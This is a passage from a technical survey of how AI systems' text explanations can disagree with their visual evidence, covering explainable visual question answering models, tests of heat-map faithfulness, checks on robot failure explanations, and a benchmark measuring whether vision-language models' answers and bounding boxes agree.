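| And | #1 on #2 is dirty but not silver |

In this way, Chen and Zhao produced 1,040,830 explanations without asking anyone to write them. *Towards Reasoning-Aware Explainable VQA* (2022) reports that the explanations cover almost 98% of the balanced version of GQA and about 82,000 photographs.

Tokens such as #1 replace most object names. Names remain when there is no object to mark, as in "there is no chair to the left of #1", or when the question asks what something is, as in "#1 is cap". The chair example handles a missing object better than the bird system's grounding model, which drew a box for a backpack that was not there.

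The format is less convenient for readers, which *Towards Reasoning-Aware Explainable VQA* lists as a limitation of the dataset. Some explanations are cryptic. For a question about which side of a photograph a pink grapefruit is on, the explanation is "#1 is located at (0, 0.4)".

"Reasoning-aware" refers to the steps in GQA's program, which are not necessarily the steps a trained model follows. In the REX model, the answer and the explanation start from the same internal summary of the question and photograph, and the answer does not depend on the finished explanation. A REX explanation can therefore give valid reasoning for an answer that the model reached another way.

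### How REX chooses a region

The model generates its explanation one token at a time. At step $i$, a list of numbers $T_i$ represents the state of the text, and a list $V_n$ represents each of the $N$ candidate regions that an object detector has supplied. The dot product $T_i\cdot V_n$ is high when the two lists are similar. REX converts these similarities into probabilities:

$$S_i^n=\frac{e^{T_i\cdot V_n}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{T_i\cdot V_j}}$$

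If three regions have dot products of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A table of zeros and ones, $M$, then assigns each region's probability to its token, so that the probability of region 0 goes to "#0":

$$P_{\text{region}}=S_i\,M$$

The model also calculates a probability for each entry in its vocabulary from the text alone, $P_{\text{word}}=\mathrm{softmax}(W_f\cdot T_i)$. Words such as "is" have no region, so the model needs a way to choose between the two sets of probabilities. A gate estimates the probability that the next token should refer to a region:

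$$\hat g_i=\sigma(W_g\cdot T_i)$$

The function $\sigma$ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and the model learns the weights $W_f$ and $W_g$ during training. The final probabilities are a mixture:

$$P_{\text{next}}=\hat g_i\,P_{\text{region}}+(1-\hat g_i)\,P_{\text{word}}$$

With a gate value of 0.9, the best region in the example gets a probability of at least 0.9 × 0.67, or about 0.60. With a gate value near 0, the next token comes almost entirely from the ordinary vocabulary. Training penalises wrong answers, wrong tokens and wrong gate values.

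### What the scores measure

Chen and Zhao compared REX with Wu and Mooney's sentence generator, after training both on the new explanations with the same underlying vision-language model.

| System | Grounding score | Correct answers (GQA validation set) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No explanations | none | 64.14% |
| Wu and Mooney's generator | 33.52 | 65.17% |
| REX | 67.95 | 66.16% |

The grounding score roughly doubled. Chen and Zhao calculated it by pooling the regions that an explanation mentions and computing their IoU with the reference regions. "#1 is above #2" and "#2 is above #1" therefore get the same score, so the measure cannot detect the error in the apple and pear example.

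The average also doesn't show how many explanations contain a mismatch. An average of 67.95 could mean that nearly all explanations mark roughly the right area, or that about two thirds are perfect and the rest are completely wrong.

When training data was plentiful, REX's much better pointing to image regions raised answer accuracy by only one percentage point over Wu and Mooney's generator. The gain was larger when answers were scarce. After training both systems on all the explanations, Chen and Zhao trained them on answers to only 1% of the questions. REX then answered 57.07% correctly, compared with 51.32% for Wu and Mooney's generator.

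They also checked how often explanations contained the right attribute, using only cases where the question did not mention it. The last column shows how closely success on each attribute tracked the probability the model gave to the correct answer.

| Attribute | Recall | Correlation with the correct answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pose | 74.80% | 0.417 |
| Sport | 72.77% | 0.575 |
| Size | 65.31% | 0.574 |
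| Colour | 56.01% | 0.742 |
| Material | 49.27% | 0.708 |
| Activity | 46.58% | 0.666 |
| Shape | 40.64% | 0.548 |
| Relation | 29.00% | 0.182 |

Recall can be low because explanations leave an attribute out, not only because they get it wrong. It also depends on how many values an attribute can have, and there are probably fewer common poses than materials. Even so, relations such as "above" and "to the left of", as in the apple and pear example, have by far the lowest recall. The low correlation for relations suggests that the model often favoured the right answer without stating the right relation, in which case that part of the explanation had little to do with the answer.

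### A person who is not kneeling and an object that is not a computer

In both mismatches that Xue and colleagues found in REX's output, the explanation attaches a false description to a region token. One describes region #0 as kneeling, and the other describes region #27 as a computer. Kneeling is a pose, the attribute with the highest recall. But recall only requires the right pose to appear somewhere in the explanation, so an explanation that attaches it to the wrong person still counts as a success.

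REX's design allows such errors because it chooses the region and the description separately. For a phrase like "#0 is kneeling", the gate is high at the first token, and the model picks the region with the highest similarity. At "kneeling" the gate should be low, so the word comes from the ordinary vocabulary. None of the formulas compares "kneeling" with the features of region #0. Both choices depend on the state of the text, so training can make them agree in most cases, but nothing guarantees it. The training penalty is also calculated for each token, with no separate penalty for a false combination.

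Region tokens lack a clue that ordinary words provide. A language model is unlikely to generate "the banana is a computer", because people rarely write such things. But #27 is only a position in a list of regions, which might hold a lamp in one photograph and a dog in another, so patterns in language don't make "#27 is computer" unlikely.

Errors can also enter through the training data. REX can only choose among the detector's regions, which may not line up with the reference boxes in GQA. Chen and Zhao therefore replaced each reference box with the detected region that had the highest IoU with it, however low that was. If the detector missed a computer, the closest region might be the desk under it, and the model would learn from an example that uses the desk's token for the computer. Xue and colleagues add that one box may contain several objects. A box around a standing person could include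 someone kneeling in front of them.

It is unclear from the two published examples which of these causes was responsible. Three of the survey's four authors later developed VCIN, a successor to REX, and presented it in *Variational Causal Inference Network for Explanatory Visual Question Answering* (Xue, Qian and Xu, 2023). VCIN models relations among words, regions and the tokens of the explanation. OpenCodePapers' leaderboard *explanatory visual question answering on gqa* lists a grounding score of 77.33 for VCIN and 70.79 for the best version of REX. A higher score means better overlap with the reference regions, but it does not measure how often the description of a region is false.

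### Free sentences with boxes

Another way to get agreement is to make the text depend more directly on the heat map. *MEGL* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) does this for image classification. Its system computes a Grad-CAM heat map for a classifier and uses it to dim the less important parts of the photograph. A language model then generates the explanation from both the original and the dimmed version. Errors in the text lead to adjustments in the classifier, which change the heat map.

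This differs from retouching a heat map to fit a sentence because the classifier changes too, so the map can remain faithful. The training is riskier for photographs in which nobody has marked the evidence, because the method pulls their heat maps towards the average of the human marks on other photographs. If the evidence is usually near the centre, the map will tend towards the centre even when the relevant object is in a corner.

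Li, Vosselman and Yang (2025), in *Multimodal Rationales for Explainable Visual Question Answering*, returned to question answering but dropped REX's templates, which they considered too dependent on scene graphs. Their system, MRVQA, outputs an answer, a freely worded sentence and a set of boxes. When asked whether all the zebras in a photograph face the same way, it answers "No", explains that one is looking in the opposite direction and draws a box around that zebra.

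To train it, they needed sentences with matching boxes. They took an existing set of questions, answers and explanations and matched the 1,247 nouns that occurred more than 20 times to 80 kinds of object that already had boxes in the photographs. "Girl", for example, became "person". This matching included some irrelevant objects and missed relevant ones. For the question "What is the man doing?", with the answer "surfing", it included a box for the man but not the surfboard. Two annotators spent two weeks correcting the boxes. The final dataset has 33,726 questions and answers, with an average of 2.8 boxes each.

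MRVQA treats every box as the same kind of object, so its boxes have no labels. It never links a box to a particular word, so it cannot identify region #27 as a computer. If a sentence mentions a man, a racket and a chair and the picture has three boxes, readers have to work out which box goes with which word. In that respect, MRVQA is closer to a sentence beside a heat map than to REX.

Li and colleagues also proposed a score for the whole explanation, called the visual-textual similarity score (vtS). It combines text similarity (TS) with the average precision (AP) of the boxes, which is high when the system finds the reference boxes and draws few others:

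$$TS=\frac{1+\cos(\text{generated text},\,\text{reference text})}{2},\qquad vtS=\frac{2\cdot TS\cdot AP}{TS+AP}$$

The cosine compares numerical representations of the two sentences. The second formula is a harmonic mean, which stays low if either part is low. On the new dataset, MRVQA scored 59.16%, VCIN 57.89%, REX 56.38%, Wu and Mooney's system 53.82% and the Pointing and Justification Model 49.19%. For systems that could not draw boxes, a separate detector placed the boxes based on their sentences, so the scores do not measure how well the older systems could point on their own.

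MRVQA's total also indicates how good its boxes are, and they are probably weaker than its text. TS cannot exceed 1, so a vtS of 59.16% requires an average precision of at least 42%. If TS were 0.9, the average precision would be about 44%.

A more basic problem with using vtS to test for mismatches is that it never compares the sentence with the boxes. It only compares the sentence with a reference sentence and the boxes with reference boxes. Suppose the reference says that one zebra is looking to the right, and a system outputs "One zebra is looking to the left" with a perfect box around the right-facing zebra. TS would probably be high because the sentences differ by one word, and AP would be perfect. The explanation would score well even though its text contradicts what the box shows.

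In one example from Li and colleagues, VCIN was asked whether the man on a bench was alive. The "man" was a statue, and VCIN correctly answered "No", but its explanation focused on a woman in the photograph instead of the statue.

### Testing the heat maps

Wu and Mooney's measures use Grad-CAM and LIME to find out what influenced an answer, so they are only as good as those methods. Researchers rarely know what a model relied on when it answered a question about a photograph, so they cannot easily check such methods. Belsare, Nikhil and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *GridVQA-X* by training models whose strategy they could control.

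Their images are grids of coloured shapes, and a typical question is "How many blue pentagons are left of the red circle?" They trained the same architecture on two sets of grids. In one set, some blue pentagons are not left of the circle, so the model has to check positions. In the other, all of them are, so counting the blue pentagons always gives the right answer.

The model trained on the easier grids learned this shortcut. It answered every question correctly on those grids but only 49% on the others. On questions that combined two positions, with shapes and colours both specified, accuracy fell to 8%. The model still correctly answered every question that didn't involve positions.

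A faithful heat map should look different for the two models. The shortcut model does not use the red circle, for instance, so the circle should not stand out in its map. Belsare and colleagues measured the share of each map's weight that fell on the objects that determine the correct answer. With a method called MultiViz, the share was about 0.44 for both models. With MultiSHAP, it was 0.616 for the model that checks positions and 0.689 for the model that uses the shortcut.

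They interpret the second result as a preference for shortcuts. Part of the difference could also come from the grids, if each model was scored on its own set. The easier set has no blue pentagons in the wrong place, so a method that highlights every blue pentagon will put more weight on the right ones.

MultiSHAP's maps are clearer evidence. They fitted individual objects fairly well, with an IoU above 0.5, but they also covered shapes of the right colour and type in the wrong positions. The method found the objects but missed the relation between them, as in Chen and Zhao's example with the two fruits. MultiViz had an IoU below 0.05. DIME spread its weight so widely that its score rose in crowded grids just because the correct objects took up more space. These results cover only one architecture and very simple images, but a method that fails on them is hard to trust on a busy street scene.

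A common check on photographs is the deletion test, a form of erasure that removes the highlighted parts of the image step by step. If the heat map is good, the model's confidence should fall quickly. In *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026) tried this with the question "Is there a tennis racket?", using a box that a person had drawn around the correct object as a stand-in for a perfect explanation. Removing the boxed area barely changed the model's confidence, so the box received a very poor score.

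Ky and colleagues argue that the deletion test is at fault, because the wording of a question can be enough for a model to answer it, so confidence stays high even when the racket is gone. But this does not prove that the box was a faithful explanation. The test gives a low score both when the model answered from the words alone and when it used the words and the racket but either was sufficient. The low score is fair only in the first case, where the box correctly marks the racket in the scene but the model did not use it.

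The problem also affects comparisons between methods. Ky and colleagues ranked the same methods once by removing parts of the image and once by removing words from the question. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.06, so a method's position in one did not predict its position in the other.

They proposed a measure that removes both together. Let $f(I,T)$ be the model's confidence with the full image and question, and let $I^-$ and $T^-$ be the image and question without the highlighted parts. The core of the measure is

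$$f(I,T)-f(I^-,T)-f(I,T^-)+f(I^-,T^-)$$

If the model loses all confidence when either highlighted part is missing, the result is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. If it needs only the words, the result is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. If either part is enough by itself, the result is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. The full measure repeats this calculation for increasing shares of the highlighted parts, does the same while adding them to a blurred image and an empty question, and averages the results.

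This measures how well a method identifies the image parts and words that the model uses together. The human box would still score about 0 if the model answered the racket question from the words alone. A low score can therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model did not combine the two inputs.

Eight methods tested on three open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters did little better than random highlighting. Random highlighting scored 0.073 and Grad-CAM 0.084. LLaVA-CAM and TAM, two newer methods designed for vision-language models, each scored 0.081. The best method, AttnLRP, which traces an answer back through the model's layers, scored 0.102. These differences are statistically reliable because the test used thousands of examples, but they are small compared with the variation between examples (a standard deviation of about 0.10 to 0.14).

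Grad-CAM's weak result also matters for the earlier attempt to make explanations faithful, because Wu and Mooney used Grad-CAM to decide which human explanations fitted the model's reasoning. They applied it to whole objects in a much simpler network, where it may have worked better. If it did not, the 0.56 agreement between their Grad-CAM results for answers and explanations would be weak evidence of what the model had used.

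## Robot failures: a text account that contradicts the robot's own view of the scene

A household robot that fails at a task can explain the failure with a sentence and an annotated picture from its camera. The robot also keeps a record of the objects it has detected and where they are, so a program can check the sentence against that record. Pramanick and Rossi (2024) developed such a check in *Multimodal Coherent Explanation Generation of Robot Failures* and proposed ways to repair explanations that fail it.

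### The remote control under the book

In the main example, a robot fails to turn on a television. According to the text, the failure happened at 01:03 because the robot could not locate the remote control. But the labels over the camera image show that the robot had detected a remote control on a table, with a book on top of it.

Both parts start from the same observations. The text comes from a method that Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, designed for explaining robot failures:

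1. An object detector and a depth camera locate the objects, and fixed rules determine how they are related. One object is "inside" another, for example, if more than half of its measured points lie within the other's outline.
2. A program turns each important moment into a note that lists the robot's action, the visible objects, their relations and any sounds.
3. A language model reads the notes and judges whether the robot achieved each subgoal. If it finds a failure, it explains the cause in a sentence or two.

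For the picture, Pramanick and Rossi draw part of the scene graph over the camera image, keeping only the objects involved in the current action and those directly related to them. They also show the robot's plan up to that moment.

They attribute the false claim about the remote control to hallucination by the language model. *HEAL* (2025), a study of language models that plan actions for simulated robots, reports a related problem. When a task didn't fit the scene, models produced plans with objects that weren't there.

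A language model's description of the world can also differ from what the robot perceives. The model is trained on text written by people, so it may wrongly attribute human abilities or limits to a particular robot. For instance, a person might expect a remote control under a book to be hidden, while the robot recognises it from one exposed corner.

The remaining cause is timing. At 01:03, when the robot tries to switch on the television, its camera shows only the switched-off television on its stand. Whatever went wrong with the remote control happened earlier and elsewhere, so a picture of the moment of failure can't show it.

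### Mismatch as a question of entailment

Pramanick and Rossi define a mismatch using textual entailment, an idea from language research. One text entails another if a person who read the first would conclude that the second is true. "A book is lying on the remote control" entails "The remote control is under a book" and contradicts "Nothing is lying on the remote control". It neither entails nor contradicts "The batteries are flat".

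They break each part of an explanation into propositions, which are small statements such as on_top(book, remote-control). If $G$ is the set of propositions in the graphical part and $T$ the set in the text, the pair is contradictory when

$$\exists\, g\in G,\ \exists\, t\in T:\quad g\perp t$$

where $\perp$ means "contradicts". The pair is supported when it is not contradictory and

$$\exists\, g\in G,\ \exists\, t\in T:\quad g\models t$$

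where $\models$ means "entails". Any other pair is unsupported. (The paper's formula for unsupported pairs is slightly wrong and would cover every pair, but the worked example makes the intention clear.)

The television task provides an example of each class:

| Graphical part | Text | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The remote control is on the table and the book is on top of it. | A book is blocking the remote control. | Supported |
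| The remote control is on the table and the book is on top of it. | The robot could not locate the remote control. | Contradictory |
| The television is on its stand and switched off. | The robot could not locate the remote control. | Unsupported |

A human expert wrote the text in the first row, and the other two rows use the language model's explanation. The same false sentence contradicts one picture but is only unsupported by another.

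Under these rules, one contradiction outweighs any amount of support, which seems right for an explanation. The requirement for support is weaker, since one entailed proposition is enough. If the text were "A book is blocking the remote control and the television is unplugged", the pair would count as supported even if the picture showed nothing about the plug. *OmniHallu*'s stricter definition would count the claim about the plug as a hallucination.

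The classes also depend on background knowledge. "The remote control is on the table" contradicts "The robot could not locate it" only because the picture shows just what the robot has detected. Otherwise, the remote control could be on the table without the robot having noticed it. Writing rules for every such case would be impractical, so Pramanick and Rossi trained a neural network to classify the pairs.

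The network receives the explanation together with the scene graph or the plan, written as text. It compares the explanation with each of them separately, and the whole explanation counts as contradictory if it conflicts with either. Because the network never receives the camera image, it can test whether the explanation agrees with the robot's representation of the scene, but not whether that representation is accurate. If the detector mistakes a black phone for the remote control, the error enters both the notes and the labels on the picture. The text and the labels may then agree, and only a person looking at the image underneath would notice the phone.

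### Contradictions in the data

Pramanick and Rossi hand-labelled 260 pairs from RoboFail, Liu and colleagues' dataset of robot failures, and found 29 contradictions, or about 11%.

This is only a rough guide to how often such systems contradict themselves. The 260 pairs include explanations by human experts, who probably make fewer such errors, so the rate for the language model alone may be higher. The researchers also left out cases where the model didn't identify the moment of failure. They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already dated in 2024.

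Twenty-nine contradictions are too few to train a network, so a program generated another 1,240 examples from four tasks, such as boiling water and making coffee. The program took a plan and a scene graph from RoboFail and introduced an error. It might replace an object or a relation, add a negation, delete an action or reverse the order of two actions. Because the program introduced the error itself, it could label each example automatically.

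### How well the checker worked

Pramanick and Rossi report their results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision $P$, the share of a checker's alarms that are correct, with recall $R$, the share of real cases that it finds:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose a set contains ten contradictions, and a checker flags twelve pairs, six of them correctly. Its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.55. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one.

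They trained their network first on general textual entailment, using 763,913 pairs of ordinary sentences, and then on the robot examples. They compared it with two networks trained only on general entailment and two trained only on the robot examples.

| Network | Contradictions, all test pairs | Macro F1, all test pairs | Contradictions, new tasks | Macro F1, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
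| RoBERTa, general entailment only | 0.26 | 0.29 | not reported | not reported |
| DeBERTa, general entailment only | 0.24 | 0.23 | not reported | not reported |
| BERT, robot examples only | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| DeBERTa, robot examples only | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| DeBERTa, both | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.59 |

Training on both kinds of data helped, especially in comparisons with the plan, where the order of the actions matters. In those comparisons, the full network scored 0.81 on contradictions, and the best alternative scored 0.42.

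The 0.87 is weak evidence of how the classifier would perform on explanations produced by a robot, because most of the test pairs were artificial. Of the 364 test pairs, 80 came from three tasks absent from the training data: making salad, warming water and storing an egg. The other 284 were a random fifth of the remaining data, 87% of which was generated. About 250 of the test pairs must therefore have contained the same kinds of programmed change as the training examples. The classifier may have learned to recognise traces of those changes, as happened with the false captions that Madhyastha and colleagues could detect without the photographs. Pramanick and Rossi report no comparable test with the text alone.

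All 80 pairs from the new tasks were hand-labelled, so they are a more realistic test. If the network's precision and recall for contradictions were about equal on these pairs, an F1 of 0.52 would mean that it missed roughly half of the contradictions and that roughly half of its alarms were false. The new tasks may not be the only reason for the drop from 0.87, because these pairs also differ from the rest in having no programmed changes. The 0.52 is also imprecise, because at the overall rate of 11%, 80 pairs would contain only about nine contradictions.

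The networks with only general training did worst at recognising support, with F1 scores of 0.11 and 0.03, probably because entailment normally requires the whole second text to follow from the first, while here a single proposition is enough. This matters for other robotics research that uses such networks without further training. *CoRI* (2025) describes a system that announces what a robot is about to do. It scored the announcements against a reference paragraph with a RoBERTa network trained on the same general entailment data. Both texts were ordinary prose, so the network may well have been more reliable there. But the score measures whether an announcement matches the robot's planned motion, and a paragraph about the plan may leave out what the camera showed.

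Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection*, similarly used an entailment model for first-person videos of people carrying out instructions. They measured how coherent vision-language models' reasoning was when they judged whether a person had completed a task, and found that the models did poorly without extra training.

### Two repairs and what they assume

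Pramanick and Rossi propose a different repair for each kind of mismatch. If the text is unsupported, they assume the text is correct and the picture comes from the wrong moment. A program checks the other moments when the scene graph changed until it finds a picture that supports the text. If no moment fully supports the text, the program accepts one where either the scene graph or the plan supports it.

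This should work well when the text is true. If the expert's sentence about the book appears beside a picture of the television, the search can replace it with the picture of the table. But the television example shows how the assumption can fail. Beside the picture from 01:03, the language model's false sentence is unsupported but not contradicted, so the program would treat it as true and look for evidence. It might pass over the picture of the table, which contradicts the sentence, and choose a moment when the camera was facing a wall. Pramanick, Raggioli and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Incoherence in Multimodal Explanations of Robot Failures*, count a picture without a detected remote control as support for a robot's statement that it could not find one. Checking every moment for contradictions before accepting a picture would reduce this risk.

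If the text contradicts the picture, the program treats the text as wrong and replaces it with a template that gives only the task, the failed action and the time. For the television, the result would be something like "The robot failed to turn on the television because it was unable to switch it on at 01:03."

Blaming the text for a mismatch is reasonable in RoboFail's simulated scenes, because Liu and colleagues gave their system correct information about objects and their states from the simulator. It is riskier with a real camera. Their method correctly explained 86 of 100 simulated failures but only 22 of 30 real ones, and they attribute the decline to perception errors.

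The new sentence about the television no longer contradicts the picture, but it also no longer explains why the robot failed. Vague sentences contain fewer claims that could contradict a picture, so a checker that rewards agreement will favour them. Pramanick and Rossi acknowledge that the template is less specific and suggest pointing out the contradiction to the language model and asking it to try again. They tested neither repair and left a user study for later.

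An earlier experiment suggests that users are worse at identifying the cause of a robot's failure when they aren't told the reason for it. In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) showed 70 people a simulated robot failing to move objects in a kitchen. Some participants were told only which action failed, such as "Robot could not find the object". Others were also told why, for example that the object was hidden from view. Those told the reason improved significantly more at identifying the cause than those told only the action. They were also better at suggesting a solution than people given no explanation, but Das and colleagues report no significant advantage over people told only the action. Each of the five groups had only 13 to 15 people.

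The problem is the missing cause, and templates can otherwise work well. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) cites a user study in which people found a language model's explanations of a robot less understandable and less trustworthy than templated ones. A template could include a relation from the scene graph, such as the book being on top of the remote control. The explanation would then agree with the picture and still give the user something to act on.

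### Keeping the cause and checking the scene

More recent systems try to prevent false statements without leaving the cause out of the explanation. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives a home robot five explainers, each for one function, such as navigation or asking a person for help. A selector chooses the one that fits the question. In a test with 180 explanations per method, 7% of HEXAR's explanations contained a false statement, compared with 28% when a single language model read all the robot's logs. HEXAR also identified the true cause more often (97% against 73%).

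Running all five explainers and merging their output was no better than using the single model, with false statements in 32% of cases. In one case, the robot could not move because it was charging. The merged explanation included this cause but falsely added that the robot's plan had been wrong. HEXAR's explanations contain less information than the merged ones, but they leave out irrelevant material and keep the cause. They are text-only so far, and the researchers suggest adding bounding boxes to explain errors in detecting people.

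Another approach is to inspect the scene before writing the explanation. *RAIDER* (2025) describes a language-model agent that generates questions about the scene and answers them using software tools. Its explanations were correct in 88.83% of cases. Of the errors, 47.4% occurred because the agent skipped a necessary check, such as whether another object was blocking the target object. In another 26.3% of errors, the agent had all the necessary information but drew the wrong conclusion.

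*KITE* (Hosseinzadeh, Wong and Dayoub, 2026) addresses the timing problem by giving a vision-language model a small set of frames from the robot's video, chosen at moments of strong movement. Each frame comes with labelled detections and a simple overhead diagram of the scene. The model must name the frame in which the failure occurred and refer to specific frames in its summary, so a user can look at the evidence. In one laboratory example, the model inferred from the diagrams that a cup had not moved.

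In simulation, KITE raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 52% to 88% at detecting whether a failure had occurred, and from 22% to 55% at identifying when. On real recordings, the gains were only one and two percentage points. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues scored the written explanations by their similarity to a reference text, so a sentence could score well while citing a frame that doesn't support it.

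A vision-language model could check the camera image directly instead of relying on the robot's record, but such models make spatial errors of their own. In one example from *Guardian* (2025), a model trained to detect robot failures recognised that a pot had moved to the right burner but did not detect that the pot was above the burner rather than below it.

The user may be able to settle which part is wrong. In *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, Besch, Mai and colleagues (2026) built this option into a wheelchair with a robotic arm. If the user asks why the arm can't grasp a greenish cup, the system may explain that the cup isn't in the robot's record of the scene. If the user objects, a vision-language model looks for the cup in the camera image. If the model finds one, it suggests moving the wheelchair for a better view. If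 it finds nothing, or if moving doesn't help, the system adds the cup to the record anyway and asks the user to guide the arm to it.

The system accepts what the user says about an object's state without checking the camera. If the robot's record lists a microwave as closed and the user insists that it is open, the system changes the record. This corrects the record when the robot's perception was wrong, but a mistaken user can introduce an error that will appear in later explanations.

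## Answers with bounding boxes: a right answer that points to the wrong object

Many vision-language models can answer a question about a photograph and give the coordinates of a box around their evidence. A model asked about the colour of a plate may give the right colour but put the box around a different plate. In *Grounded Chain-of-Thought for Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a test called MM-GCoT to measure how often the answer and the box are both right.

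### The questions and the two prompts

The test has 994 questions of three types:

| Type | Questions | Example | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute | 459 | What colour is the plate held by the woman beside the man? | White |
| Judgement | 206 | Is the blue stuffed animal in the child's hand a bear? | Yes |
| Object | 329 | What is on the front of the bear next to the baby? | Tag |

The photographs and labelled objects come from Visual Genome. Wu and colleagues built a graph of the relations between objects in each photograph and sampled paths through it, for example from a man to the woman beside him to the plate in her hand. They used each path to fill in templates, which a language model rewrote as questions. People then checked the test questions. To find the plate, a model has to find the man and the woman first, and other plates may be in view.

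Most models don't give an answer and a box together unless prompted to, so Wu and colleagues used two prompts. With the answer-first prompt, the model answers the question and then gives the box in a later turn. With the grounding-first prompt, it gives the box and then answers. An answer counts as right if it matches the reference text, and a box counts as right if its IoU with the reference box is above 0.5.

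### The consistency formula

Wu and colleagues call their joint measure answer-grounding consistency:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac{N_{\text{both right}}}{N_{\text{both right}}+N_{\text{only answer right}}+N_{\text{only box right}}}$$

They published only percentages, but the underlying counts can be worked out. With the answer-first prompt, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 73.6% of the 459 attribute answers right, or about 338, and 72.5% of the boxes, or about 333. If $x$ is the number of questions with both right, the denominator is $338+333-x$. The published consistency is 59.8%, so

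$$\frac{x}{671-x}=0.598,\qquad x\approx 251$$

That leaves 87 right answers with a wrong box, 82 wrong answers with a right box and 39 questions with both wrong. The same calculation works for the other two types and gives all the counts below, which could be off by one or two.

| Type | Both right | Right answer, wrong box | Wrong answer, right box | Both wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attribute | 251 | 87 | 82 | 39 |
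| Judgement | 101 | 80 | 15 | 10 |
| Object | 149 | 41 | 62 | 77 |

Across all three types, about 29% of the model's right answers came with a wrong box.

The counts, unlike the consistency score, show that a right box was hardly any evidence of a right answer on attribute and judgement questions. On attribute questions, the model answered correctly 75% of the time when its box was right and 69% when the box was wrong. On judgement questions, the figures were 87% and 89%. Guessing could explain this, since judgement questions need only a yes or no, and some attributes are easy to guess (many plates are white). Alternatively, many of the "wrong" boxes may have been around the right object but badly fitted. On object questions, though, accuracy fell from 71% with a right box to 35% with a wrong one, which suggests that many of those wrong boxes did mark something else.

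The formula leaves out the last column of the table, so a model that gets both the answer and the box right on 10 questions out of 100, and both wrong on the other 90, has a consistency of 100%. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly but gets the box wrong on 20 of them has a consistency of only 80%.

Consistency also differs from agreement between the text and the box. If a model answers "white" and marks the wrong white plate, the formula counts a failure, although a reader would see no contradiction. If the model wrongly answers "blue" and marks the wrong plate, which is blue, the formula excludes the case, although the text and the box agree.

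### Results for twelve models

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models. The table shows six of them, with each figure averaged over the three question types. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Answers right (answer first) | Boxes right (answer first) | Consistency (answer first) | Answers right (box first) | Boxes right (box first) | Consistency (box first) |
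| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.8% | 48.5% | 47.2% | 29.0% | 68.1% | 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 73.1% | 64.3% | 56.8% | 52.0% | 72.6% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 74.8% | 39.6% | 39.0% | 9.6% | 75.4% | 9.7% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 67.0% | 47.2% | 42.2% | 61.4% | 59.8% | 48.3% |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 65.2% | 40.1% | 35.4% | 58.9% | 47.6% | 37.2% |
| LLaVA-7B | 70.0% | 9.8% | 10.1% | 59.4% | 4.1% | 5.3% |

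The paper's text contradicts its tables in places. For example, the text gives LLaVA-OneVision-72B a consistency of 11.1%, but the table lists 15.8% for that model and 11.1% for the 7B version. InternVL2.5-78B's results on attribute questions for boxes (41.8%) and consistency (33.1%) are also the same under both prompts, although its answer accuracy changed. This may be a copying error.

Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models are no less prone to this problem. With the answer-first prompt, the largest model did worse than the second-largest in two of the three families with several sizes. In the third, LLaVA-OneVision, consistency rose with size, but only to 15.8%. The Qwen models' answers were about equally accurate, so their differences in consistency come almost entirely from the boxes.

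### Wrong objects, poor boxes and ignored instructions

Consistency can't be higher than the lower of the two accuracies divided by the higher. LLaVA-7B's limit is 9.8/70.0, or 14%, so its consistency of 10.1% mainly reflects how rarely it drew an acceptable box.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, by contrast, could clearly find the objects and draw boxes around them, because it had the best box accuracy of all 12 models with the grounding-first prompt. Yet it got only 39.6% of the boxes right when it answered first. In one of the paper's examples, it gave the right answer but marked an irrelevant object with similar attributes.

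When the 72B model had to draw the box first, its answer accuracy fell to 9.6%. It got one of 329 object questions right (0.3%) and 23.3% of judgement questions, far below chance for yes-or-no questions. The model got three quarters of the answers right with the other prompt, so it most likely output something other than the short answer that the scoring expected. Wu and colleagues give a similar explanation for the 3B version, saying it failed to follow the output instructions. The 72B model's consistency of 9.7% with this prompt is therefore weak evidence about mismatches.

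Coordinates can also cause errors because models write them in different formats. *BOP-Refer* (2026), a test of locating objects, gives each model family its own prompt. GPT and Claude models write boxes in pixels with the horizontal position first, while Gemini models put the vertical position first and use a scale from 0 to 1,000. If an image is 2,000 pixels wide and 1,000 high, and an object spans 1,000 to 1,400 pixels across and 100 to 300 down, a perfect box in Gemini's format is [100, 500, 300, 700]. A program that reads those numbers as pixels with the horizontal position first will draw a box in the lower left, with an IoU of 0.

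Such a mistake can ruin a good model's score. In *PointerBench* (2026), where models have to click on small targets on a screen, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 83.2% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.2%. The Gemini results used raw coordinates, with no conversion. The same Gemini model came first in a test of citing evidence with boxes, described below, so the coordinate format is a much likelier explanation for its low score than poor visual ability.

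Reference boxes can also differ in whether they include the hidden parts of an object. *BOP-Refer* requires a box around the whole object. If a counter hides half of a person, a box around the whole person has an IoU of 0.5 with a box around the visible half, which would be too low to pass in MM-GCoT.

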